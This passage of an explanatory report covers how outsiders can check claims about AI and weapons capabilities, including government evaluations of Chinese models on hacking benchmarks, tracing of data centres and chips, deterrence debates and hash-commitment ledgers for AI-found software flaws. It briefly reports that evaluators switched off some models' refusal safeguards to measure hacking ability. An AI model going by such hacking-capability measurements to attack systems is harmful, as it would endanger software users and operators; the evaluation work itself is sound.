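| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking exercises | 32 | 46 | 71 |

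DeepSeek nearly matches the American models on the first three tests and falls well behind on the others. Leaked answers may explain part of this pattern, because outsiders cannot see the questions in PortBench or in this version of ARC-AGI-2. Leaks can't explain all of it, because DeepSeek also falls behind on the hacking exercises, which CAISI drew from a public website. The first two tests also do little to rank strong models, whose scores are already close to the 100% maximum.

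To turn such results into one number, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and assumes that the chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *δ*)))

It then finds the values that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to each of five subject areas, and rescales them so that each 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 points, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time, and Opus 4.6 about 76%.

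CAISI's findings on GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, were much like those on DeepSeek. Z.ai said the model's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI reproduced two of the company's published scores and agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best model with public weights. But its results did not support Z.ai's comparison with the best American models. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, against 61% for Opus 4.8, and CAISI judged its overall ability to be about the same as that of GPT-5.2, a model from the previous December.

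CAISI gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 a quicker test in July 2026, this time with Britain's AI Security Institute. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking. On ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. The leading American models scored about 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious result, while the best American models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

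UK AISI and CAISI also had Kimi K3 try to break into a simulated company network, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one attempt out of ten. The institutes note that the network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and that their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability comes from ExploitBench alone.

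Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came out in August. *GLM-5.3* (2026), the company's page for the model, claims 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double GLM-5.2's score. The page also lists 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 24.4% for GLM-5.2, the same scores the two governments had found. Z.ai's notes describe an ExploitBench run only for GLM-5.3, so the company may have copied the other two scores. CAISI's own earlier run gave GLM-5.2 21.4%, so a difference in setup alone can move a score by three points, but it is unlikely to account for a jump of thirty.

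### Should a rival government be the judge?

CAISI is hardly neutral. When it published its first DeepSeek evaluation, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said in a statement on NIST's website that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The centre has since changed its name. Its tasks, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include assessing "adversary" systems and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests CAISI may have a political agenda. It notes that CAISI's DeepSeek V4 report describes a widening gap, while independent measurements show a roughly constant one.

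CAISI's scores are more balanced than the minister's statements. In the scores it published in December 2025, DeepSeek V3.1 beats Anthropic's Opus 4 on both mathematics tests and narrowly on science questions, and Kimi K2 Thinking beats GPT-5 on one of the mathematics tests. If CAISI were faking results, it would probably not have published those scores or used Z.ai's prompt to raise GLM-5.2's scores.

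A better objection is that CAISI wrote PortBench, which supplies some of the strongest evidence against the Chinese models, and keeps it secret. Secrecy stops the answers from leaking, but it also makes the result a capability claim without independent verification. Another is that in the 2026 tests, CAISI switched off some of the American models' safeguards so that they would not refuse to hack. That is the right way to measure the most a model can do, but ordinary customers can't buy the versions CAISI tested.

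CAISI's estimate of eight months is higher than others, but not drastically. Britain's AISI put models with public weights four to seven months behind on its own hacking tests. The Cipher Brief reports that Epoch AI's broader estimate is about seven months, and that DeepSeek acknowledged a gap of three to six months when it released V4. The gap DeepSeek acknowledged was larger than its chosen benchmarks suggested.

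*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in October by the state-owned newspaper China Daily, puts the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. That figure can be consistent with a gap of eight months. DeepSeek V4 is 3 points behind GPT-5.5 on the school mathematics test and 34 points behind on PortBench, so the percentage depends heavily on which tests are included.

American officials make loose claims too. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that models distilled from American ones seem comparable only on selected benchmarks and do not match the originals' full performance. That fits DeepSeek V4 quite well, whether or not distillation is the reason. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that the claim had been true a few months earlier but no longer always held, and cited the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM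 5.1.

### Has anyone checked a claim about military AI?

In 2025 and 2026, no outsiders seem to have tested a government's claim about what a military AI system could do and published the result. Armies do not release their targeting software to the public. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China also runs models it has not released, so the true gap between the US and China could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes President Trump as saying "we're beating China by a lot", which is too vague to test.

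The claim that comes closest to having been checked concerns Ukraine's drone raid on Russian airfields in June 2025. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, and that AI had taken over the guidance of some drones when they lost their signal. Within days, American officials told Reuters that the raid had hit up to 20 aircraft and destroyed about 10. Satellite pictures and Ukraine's own footage confirmed serious damage. None of this showed how much the AI contributed, since a human pilot with a good connection could have done the same damage. As with the Burevestnik, outsiders could confirm the event much more easily than the technology behind it.

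### How a record can mislead

A bad record is a reason to ask for more evidence, but the next claim may still be true. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, explained that the model had only found existing papers that he had not known about, and Weil deleted the post. Anyone who then decided to ignore OpenAI's announcements about mathematics would have wrongly dismissed the new multiplication methods a year later, when the technology had improved. OpenAI did have to withdraw three other papers released at the same time.

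In the Burevestnik case, Putin's earlier announcements similarly justified doubting Gerasimov, but they could not show what Russian engineers had achieved since then.

A good record can also mislead if the claimant earned it on claims that were easy to check. DeepSeek and Z.ai publish their models' weights, so they know that anyone with enough chips can rerun their tests and expose false results. Their accuracy about these models is weak evidence of how accurately either company would describe a model it didn't release.

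## Looking for traces the claimant cannot hide

A claimant's record is a guide to how honest it has been, but not to what it has built since. To find that out, outsiders can look for traces, the effects that a real programme has on its surroundings. A long missile test needs ships, aircraft and empty airspace, and training a large AI model needs buildings, chips and a lot of electricity. Hiding all of that is hard. But most traces come from the preparations, which look much the same whether the test succeeds or fails.

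### The evidence for the October 2025 flight

Before a missile test, Russia warns aircraft to stay away. The Barents Observer's *No radiation measured in Norway* (2025) reports that the warnings for 21 October closed a large area around Novaya Zemlya. That fits Gerasimov's date and suggests that Russia planned to fly something there, but such closures are common around the archipelago between August and October. Russia's annual nuclear exercise, Grom, also took place the next day, so the closure alone does not show that Russia tested the Burevestnik.

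The ships are a more specific sign. Several vessels with links to the test programme had taken up positions on both sides of Novaya Zemlya, in the Barents Sea and the Kara Sea. Iversen told The Insider in August 2026 that many of the civilian ships the programme charters return year after year. He was fairly confident that a pattern of ships east and west of the northern island accompanies tests. But the ships had just sailed out in that pattern and turned back, which he took for a rehearsal, so the pattern can appear without a launch.

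The movements of one ship, the *Rossita*, hint at nuclear material. Rosatom uses it to carry spent reactor fuel. It was on standby off the Kola Peninsula at the time, and it had called at Novaya Zemlya after earlier test seasons. But the ship routinely carries spent fuel, so it may have been there for other reasons. Even if it did go to collect the wreck, that wouldn't show that the reactor had run for 15 hours, because a reactor that had never started would also need to be collected.

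Aircraft belonging to Rosatom and the armed forces were at Rogachevo, the archipelago's only airport. Russia normally bases two Il-976s and an A-50 radar plane there for the tests. The Il-976 has equipment for detecting radiation, according to The Barents Observer. The crews of such aircraft could well have recorded how far the missile flew and whether its reactor was running, but only Russia has the recordings. The same number of these aircraft came in earlier seasons, when no missile flew nearly as far, according to Gerasimov.

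Satellite images show the launch site at Pankovo, about 170 kilometres north of the airport, in some detail. It has two launch rails under a retractable cover, so an image taken at the right moment can show a launcher raised. But in late October the midday sun there is only about six degrees above the horizon. Lewis noted at the time, in a post that TWZ reproduced, that the evidence from the weeks before the test was almost all ship tracking, because there are few satellite images from that far north so late in the year. Radar satellites, like the one Lewis used in 2021, can take images in the dark and through cloud. But a satellite passes over in minutes, so it could not have followed a missile for 15 hours.

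The suspected deployment site Eveleth found near Vologda is useful evidence of what Russia intends. In April 2025 he reported that workers were installing launchers and covers there, and that lightning rods suggested the missiles would spend long periods on the pads. That was six months before the long flight, so the work was not a response to the flight's success.

The US Air Force could have collected the best evidence about the reactor. Its WC-135 aircraft sample the air for radioactive particles, and one of them flew around the Barents Sea on 5 August 2025. The Air Force told TWZ that the crew was doing "routine background collection" and that it had planned the deployment months ahead. Analysts need to know what was in the air before a test to recognise anything new afterwards, especially in a region with so many other Russian reactors. But a flight in August could not detect a leak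 in October, and any later samples would have gone to the US government, which has good reasons to keep such results secret.

Together, these traces are convincing evidence that Russia was testing a Burevestnik around 21 October. But nearly all of them would have looked the same if the missile had crashed after ten minutes.

### What Norway confirmed

The best outside evidence about the flight itself comes from Norway. The statement that Radio Canada International carried in October 2025 confirmed only the launch and its site. The Norwegian Intelligence Service published its yearly threat assessment, *Focus* (2026), on 6 February, and its chapter *A global technology and arms race* (2026) puts the distance flown at "several thousand kilometres".

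That confirms much more than a launch, since even three thousand kilometres would be more than eighty times the longest flight in the 2018 leak, but it does not confirm 14,000 kilometres. The service may doubt Gerasimov's figure, may have counted only the part of the flight it tracked, or may have been vague to protect its methods. It places the flight "over a test site on Novaya Zemlya", an archipelago about 850 kilometres long. To cover 14,000 kilometres there, the missile would have had to fly the length of the archipelago more than sixteen times, and anyone who did not track every loop would find the total distance hard to measure.

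Norway's statement also does not fully confirm that the reactor worked. The service writes that the missile "has nuclear propulsion" and has shown "extreme range", which suggests that it thinks the engine works, but it does not say outright that the reactor drove this flight. The distance it gives is too vague to settle the matter. With kerosene in place of its reactor, the missile could fly about 3,400 kilometres, or about 4,200 if it needed less thrust as it got lighter, so ordinary fuel would be enough for a flight of three thousand kilometres but not seven thousand.

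The service has no reason to help Russia, though a military intelligence agency may gain if a neighbour seems threatening. In this case it was restrained, giving a vaguer and apparently lower figure than Gerasimov's. It also expects the missile to need years more testing before Russia can deploy it.

President Trump's reaction provides no evidence on either point. According to The Kyiv Independent, he said the United States had a nuclear submarine just off the Russian coast, and that Putin should end the war in Ukraine instead of testing missiles. He was comparing arsenals and neither confirmed nor disputed the distance.

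### Why "nothing abnormal" was weak evidence

If Hecla and Kemp are right that air flows directly through the reactor, the missile should leave some radioactivity. On 26 October, the day of Gerasimov's report, Norway's radiation authority told The Barents Observer that it had "not measured anything abnormal". Its spokesperson, Hallfrid Simonsen, did not take this as a sign that the reactor had not run, pointing out that any release would take a long time to reach Norway and then to show up in the measurements.

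Norway monitors the air by drawing it through filters, which staff change once a week, on different days at different stations. The test was on a Tuesday, so a filter installed the day before would not have been due for removal until Monday 27 October, the day after Simonsen spoke. Apart from Svalbard, the nearest station is at Svanvik, about 900 kilometres from Pankovo. A steady wind of five metres a second blowing straight towards Svanvik would take 50 hours to carry particles there. Winds in most other directions would carry them over the Arctic Ocean or Siberia, where Norway has no filters.

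The missile might also release little radioactive material. Norwegian intelligence expects that even a crash would raise radiation levels only within a few kilometres. Air filters can detect much smaller increases, but any material that reached them would already be diluted in a very large volume of air.

By August 2026, staff had had ten months to analyse the filters, so the weekly delay no longer mattered. Iversen told The Insider that, as far as he knew, neither the Norwegian stations nor other international networks had detected anything after any of the flight tests at Novaya Zemlya. This is better evidence than the first reading, but he still did not conclude that the missile leaves no trail, since detection also depends on the wind. The more likely the stations were to detect a working reactor, the more strongly the lack of detections counts against one.

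Radiation exposed the programme in 2019, after an explosion near Nyonoksa. Russia never said which weapon was involved, as PBS notes, but the United States identified it as the Burevestnik. RFE/RL concluded from documents, photographs and satellite images that the explosion happened during a botched attempt to recover a missile from the sea, and US officials confirmed this. Rosatom's account instead involved an isotope power source.

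Rosatom's version became harder to defend later that month, when Russia's own weather service reported finding barium-139, among other substances, in the air and rain at Severodvinsk. Barium-139 comes from splitting uranium or plutonium. It loses half its radioactivity every 83 minutes and is practically gone after a day, so a chain reaction must have taken place very recently. The kind of device Rosatom seemed to be describing has no chain reaction.

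A similar finding in October 2025 would have been strong evidence that the reactor had run. Barium-139 would have decayed long before anyone in Norway removed the filter, but barium-140, another fission product, has a half-life of about 13 days and would have survived. The monitors in 2019 were in a city near the explosion, but the nearest public ones in 2025 were hundreds of kilometres away.

Observers can also be too quick to attribute a radiation reading to a claimed weapon. In 2018, soon after Putin's speech, the Norwegian environmental group Bellona suggested that mysterious radiation in the northern air that winter had come from the new missile, according to The Barents Observer. That is possible, but it fits badly with the leaked American account, in which the reactor failed to start in the November test. A reactor that has never run contains almost none of the fission products that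 monitors look for. Either the leak was incomplete and a reactor ran in some other test, or the radiation came from something else. Bellona was also looking for an explanation after the fact, when Putin had just announced a weapon that seemed to provide one.

### What an AI programme leaves behind

The most visible trace of a large AI programme is the data centre, a building full of computers that needs a lot of power and cooling. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI finds these sites through news reports, satellite images and earlier research, then looks for planning documents and company statements about each one. Its researchers count the cooling units and measure the fans in satellite images to estimate how much heat the building has to get rid of, and from that how much electricity its computers use. Epoch told TechSpot that the result can be off by as much as a factor of two, depending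 on how fast the fans turn. Some obscure sites do not appear in any news report or database. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also warns that public lists of data centres vary in accuracy and completeness, and recommends satellite images as an independent check.

Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) shows what this work can achieve. Epoch estimates that Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has 237 megawatts of power for its computers, and chips with as much computing power as 199,000 Nvidia H100s. It lists Google DeepMind as the user, but marks this "speculative". So outsiders cannot be sure which part of Google uses the site, even though Google is an American company and makes no secret of the building.

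They know even less about what runs inside. At the 35% efficiency that DeepSeek's figures imply, the Omaha chips could do the arithmetic for the main stage of V3's training in about 13 hours. In a year, they could train hundreds of models of that size, one very large model, or none if Google used the site to answer customers' questions.

Power use is also an unreliable guide to growth in computing power. Epoch projects that by the third quarter of 2028 the Omaha site will have 395 megawatts and the equivalent of 904,000 H100s. Its electrical power would rise by about two-thirds while its computing power more than quadrupled, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

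Chip purchases are another trace, and they are easier to follow because so few companies make advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use Epoch's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch has traced 15.7 million of them to their owners. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes about 1.1 million to China without naming the owners. Epoch has located facilities holding only 15% of all the chips, but it looked only for very large sites, so a wider search would find more.

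Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could probably trace many of the remaining chips too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit is generous, since DeepSeek says it trained V3 on 2,048 chips. But a hidden cluster could still exceed it if a government quietly took over chips that belong to a known company.

A developer can rent chips abroad instead of owning them. A foreign cloud company then owns the building, pays for the power and orders the chips, so anyone counting data centres by country will credit the capacity to the wrong country. The remaining traces are the contract and the payments, which the cloud company can see but which don't show up in satellite images. The developer may also rent through an intermediary, in which case even the cloud company may not know who is using its chips.

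People leave traces as well. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) lists spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and interviews as ways to learn about secret AI work. Analysts can also watch where well-known researchers take jobs and whether a group has stopped publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists no longer published on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. The same silence would be weaker evidence in AI today, because companies already keep their best methods secret for commercial reasons.

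Baker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that suppliers' records could reveal an undeclared data centre, because a data centre needs many specialised parts besides its chips. Workers may also post about a building site on social media.

All of these traces concern the effort that goes into building a model. Only the effects of using it are direct evidence of what it can do. Anyone can examine a mathematical proof, for example. Hacking is harder to judge because the victims see a break-in but not whether a person or a program was behind it. Fifty break-ins in one night by the same method would suggest a program, but a government with such a model could use it sparingly and make the attacks look like the work of a skilled team.

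### How small a data centre can outsiders find?

Koopmanschap and Barten compare sites of different sizes, mostly by their cooling, which makes a data centre look different from other buildings. The table gives their findings for sites that nobody is trying to hide.

| Size in H100s | Power | What is visible from outside | What else looks like this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers beside a fairly small building | Hundreds of other data centres; factories and cryptocurrency mines have similar power use |
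| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Ordinary air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with standard air conditioning | 43% of American commercial buildings have similar units |

The claim that satellites can detect data centres down to about 10 megawatts rests on one study of a program Joshua Clymer built to find them in satellite images. In his sample, the program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that one analysis cannot establish the smallest detectable size, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

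A search's usefulness also depends on how many false alarms it raises. Suppose a program checked 100,000 large buildings, found all ten secret data centres among them, and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. Investigators would then need power records, suppliers or informants to rule out the roughly one thousand buildings flagged by mistake.

Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each. At that rate, DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would need less than three megawatts, well below the 10-megawatt line. The best published satellite method might therefore have missed the computers that trained the model behind the market panic of January 2025, if they had a building to themselves.

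These estimates are less reliable when a government hides the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with the equivalent of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, although they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. Power is less of an obstacle than it seems. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity. A state could also build a data centre in a mine, where observers who noticed the digging might not be able to tell it from mining.

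*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could train models under the sea on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, but only in demanding conditions. Because the water would carry the heat away, heat sensors would probably find the site only in very shallow or calm water. Underwater microphones and robot submarines would have a better chance, and ships would have to visit for maintenance. An underground site would be much easier to maintain and its construction easier to disguise, but it might be easier to find once built.

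### Why a missile test is easier to watch

Russian engineers have to launch the Burevestnik to find out whether it flies. They launch it from a site whose coordinates are public, in a season that observers know, with ships and aircraft that return each year. Any launch also takes place in one of the most closely watched regions on Earth. In September 2026, Nilsen reported that a Norwegian patrol plane and an American signals-intelligence aircraft were over the Barents Sea on the same day, though they may have been there for other reasons.

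An AI lab can test a new training method in a data centre it already uses every day. The method may be a few hundred lines of code, and the computers may draw no more power than before. If it makes training ten times more efficient, the lab can do the work of ten such data centres, but satellite photos will still show only one. Judging labs by their buildings can just as easily lead to overestimates, since a huge new site may belong to a company that has run out of good ideas or that has a lot of customers to serve.

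A government with the right aircraft in the right place could in principle have determined how far the missile flew and what powered it, which are the facts outsiders most want to know. Outsiders often have nothing comparable to measure for an unreleased AI model unless the developer lets inspectors in.

### Can rivals deter each other if they cannot see?

This difference matters most for a proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They define superintelligence as AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain, and expect that if only one country had it, that country could dominate the others. They argue that rivals would therefore sabotage any project that came close to building it, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, with missiles, and that this threat should deter everyone from trying. They call this Mutual Assured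 AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction.

The threat works only if each side can tell how far the other has got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives four reasons to doubt that they can. Chips, computing power and data centres are poor measures of progress, because better algorithms, designs or uses of data may matter as much. A breakthrough could come too fast for anyone to respond. The work is spread over many labs and sites, which makes it hard to monitor. And the spying needed to monitor it could raise tensions, because a spy who can measure a rival's progress can also steal the rival's work.

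Misjudging a rival's AI progress would be dangerous in either direction. If China bought many chips for a national cloud service, the United States might mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence and attack. If the United States missed a real Chinese breakthrough, it might find out too late to respond. Each side knows that the other may attack on a suspicion, which gives it a reason to strike first. A country that was ahead might also spread false information to seem behind, which would make its rival's estimates even less accurate.

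Detection must be very reliable because the prize is so large. Suppose a government would gain twenty times as much from succeeding as it would lose if a rival wrecked its project. The project would be worth trying unless the rival had a better than 95% chance of noticing and stopping it in time, so a search that misses one hidden site in ten would not be good enough.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang anticipated some of this. They want governments to develop ways to "distinguish between destabilizing AI projects and acceptable use", and to watch what AI scientists do as well as what companies build. They think spying on a rival's project would be relatively easy. If AI comes to need fewer computers in one place, they hope AI itself will help with verification. AI Frontiers replies that governments may not draw these distinctions accurately or quickly enough, and that the verification tools, which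 do not yet exist, may not be ready before the danger arrives.

The point about spying is the better answer. Satellites may not be able to detect a new algorithm, but its inventors know about it, and they write messages, keep records and sometimes change jobs. AI Frontiers itself describes security at Western labs as "shockingly lax", which undermines its case about those labs, since China could presumably learn a lot about them. It expects Chinese labs to be harder to infiltrate, though it acknowledges that many of their models are open for anyone to examine.

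Its main example is also weaker than it looks. AI Frontiers cites DeepSeek's R1, which surprised senior officials in Washington in January 2025, as progress that the usual measures failed to predict. Nobody would have predicted R1 by counting DeepSeek's chips, but DeepSeek had published R1's base model, V3, and its technical report about four weeks earlier. Reading those publications more carefully would have helped the officials more than better satellites.

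Speed is the hardest problem for MAIM. It has a reasonable chance of working against a project that needs an enormous data centre and several years, because the construction would be visible and a rival would have time to place spies. The chance is much lower if a lab already has the computers and finds a better way to use them. If such a lab could go from an ordinary model to superintelligence in days, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested is possible, a rival's spies might report the breakthrough accurately but too late for the rival to act.

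## Asking for proof that does not give the method away

A claimant can also choose to give outsiders evidence, and AI developers are often better placed to do this than missile builders. Many AI results are hard to produce but easy to check. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is right, and the answer gives no clue to how someone found it. A missile flight produces no result that outsiders can check this way. Russia could hand over recordings of a flight, but outsiders would have to decide whether the recordings were genuine.

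### Publishing the results and keeping the model

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. They contain solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Any mathematician could read the papers, even though nobody outside the company could run the model.

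About 45% of the papers came with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, according to the Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics. A Lean proof states the theorem and every step in a formal language, and Lean accepts it only if each step follows by fixed rules of logic. The check is the same whoever wrote the proof, so readers do not have to trust OpenAI. A correct proof of a slightly different theorem would also pass, so someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem, but that is much less work than checking the proof.

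The other 400 or so papers need human readers. OpenAI warned that results without Lean code might contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*), and it withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. More errors may turn up, since nobody can search hundreds of research papers for mistakes in a day.

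Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls earlier results of this kind an "existence proof". Those results show that AI can make important contributions to mathematics, but not how often, at what cost or with how much help.

The model succeeded on about 9% of the 4,000 problems, counting partial progress. OpenAI deserves some credit for letting readers calculate that rate. When it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* in August, Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not revealed how many other problems it had spent money on without success. The 9% rate still depends on OpenAI's choice of problems, since an easier set would have produced a higher one.

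Chen reports that OpenAI estimated each October result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. If that covers only the successes, and each failure used as much, the true figure is about 32 hours per result. The August figure is vaguer. OpenAI wrote that the computing needed to solve "these problems" would cost roughly $2,000, which could mean for all ten or for each. Willison took it to mean each.

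A finished proof also looks the same whether or not a mathematician steered the model towards it. In August, OpenAI disclosed that people had worked with the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that in October the model mostly received one prompt per problem. Outsiders would need the full logs to confirm either account.

### Letting someone else pick the problems

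If an outsider sets the problems, a lab cannot pick only those that suit its model. Mathematicians once tested each other this way. In 1535 Niccolò Tartaglia said he could solve a type of cubic equation but would not reveal how. He and a rival, Antonio Maria Fior, set each other 30 problems. Tartaglia solved all of Fior's, reportedly within two hours, and kept his method secret for several more years.

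First Proof is a modern test of this kind. In early 2026 eleven mathematicians took ten problems from their own unpublished research and gave AI developers a week to solve them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems*. The answers were not on the internet, so no model could have memorised them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents an internal model's attempts at all ten. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, first thought that six were probably right, then lowered this to at least five. OpenAI noted that the proofs were hard to verify without expert review.

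Five out of ten is more informative than five successes from an unknown number of attempts, but with only ten problems, the 95% confidence interval for the model's success rate on similar problems runs from 19% to 81%. OpenAI also ran the model itself, so outsiders had to take its word for how much its staff had helped. A one-week limit makes it hard to recruit a specialist for every problem, but it does not stop a mathematician on the staff from giving hints.

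In a second round, between March and June 2026, the organisers ran and graded the systems themselves. That is a better test, but unreleased models need it most, and the four systems the organisers accepted all used models that the public could already try.

A lab could take part in a test without handing over its model. An outsider could send the lab a problem at nine in the morning and ask for an answer by noon, or build a computer network and invite the lab's model to break in. The lab would have to agree to the test publicly beforehand, because otherwise it could try the problems in private and keep quiet if the model did badly.

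### Publishing a code now and the document later

A lab that finds a security flaw has to keep the details secret until someone fixes it. In the meantime it can publish a hash commitment, a short code that commits the lab to the contents of a document without revealing them.

Scientists once used anagrams to record a discovery without revealing it. In 1610 Galileo sent out a jumble of letters, which he later rearranged into a sentence about Saturn, which seemed to have a companion on either side. But letters can be rearranged in more than one way, and Johannes Kepler turned the same ones into a clumsy message about moons of Mars.

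Modern hash functions avoid this problem. A hash function is a public procedure that turns any file into a code of fixed length. One common version, SHA-256, gives these results:

| Text | First 16 characters of its code |
|---|---|
| hello | 2cf24dba5fb0a30e |
| Hello | 185f8db32271fe25 |

Changing one letter produces a completely different code. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from a code to an unknown document, or to find two documents with the same code. A lab can therefore proceed as follows:

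1. It writes a report describing the flaw.
2. It runs the report through the hash function and publishes the code.
3. It tells the software's maintainers, who fix the flaw.
4. It publishes the report. Anyone can run it through the same function and compare the codes.

If the codes match, the lab had exactly that report when it published the code. The report must be hard to guess, since anyone who suspected that it read "hello" could compute the code for "hello" and compare it with the published one. A lab can make sure of this by adding a long string of random characters to the report.

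Anthropic published such codes in April 2026. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected partners because the model was so good at hacking. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, and that more than 99% of all the flaws it had found were still unpatched. They published 15 codes for reports and working attacks covering web browsers, operating systems, a phone's lock screen and cryptography software. They promised to replace each code with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

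The deadline was 20 August for any flaw that Anthropic had already reported by 7 April. A copy of the post saved on 17 July still showed only the codes, and it is unclear whether Anthropic has since revealed what any of the 15 codes refer to.

Anthropic admitted in a footnote that the codes prove nothing about the contents of the files, which "could be empty". Anyone can check that none of the files is literally empty, because an empty file always gives the same code, which starts with 6b4e0342 in the version Anthropic used, and none of the 15 codes matches it. But the files could contain gibberish, and outsiders can't tell until Anthropic opens them.

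In May Anthropic started a much larger public ledger, for flaws that Mythos Preview and other Claude models had found in open-source software, whose code anyone can read. By 2 November it held 7,349 codes, according to Anthropic (2026). Anthropic has opened far fewer. The nearest available figure is the security company VulnCheck's count of 217 entries marked as fixed, about 3% of the total. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also counts roughly 2,100 entries that Anthropic had withdrawn or marked as duplicates.

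The figure of 217 is easy to misread. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported it as the number of flaws fixed, but Anthropic says that maintainers have patched 629. Timing may explain part of the difference. Anthropic's policy is generally to wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full details, according to Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis on a German website, compared VulnCheck's criticism with Anthropic's figures and found the criticism only partly justified.

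The ledger does have some good rules. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company never removes a code, even if it withdraws the report. This prevents the old trick of committing to several contradictory predictions and later showing only the one that came true. When Anthropic opens an entry, anyone can download the file and recompute its code. The file contains the location of the flaw and the steps to reproduce it, but only a hash of the attack program, so Anthropic can publish the report without revealing the program.

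The dates are less reliable. Anthropic takes each "date committed" from its own records, and warns that it can be earlier than the day it computed the code or first listed it. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noted in September that the ledger had received only two bulk updates. Outsiders can therefore be sure that Anthropic had a report only from the day its code first appeared in public. Somebody also has to check that Anthropic opens entries on time. In June, Garrity found ten that were still closed after the policy's 90 days, although the policy allows extensions.

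Some of the best evidence for Anthropic's claim comes from other people's records. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in CVE, the standard public catalogue of software flaws, to Anthropic, partly by reading security notices and changes to the Linux operating system. Outsiders can therefore confirm hundreds of the flaws, but not yet the thousands that Anthropic announced. KIberblick points out that they also cannot count the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own software and fix quietly.

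Even when a flaw is real and its code matches, an AI may not have found it, or a weaker AI might have been able to find it too. Schneier (2026) reports in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone can use. That is a fair reason to doubt how big an advance Mythos Preview was, although a flaw is easier to find once someone has published where it is.

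### Letting a reviewer see what the public cannot

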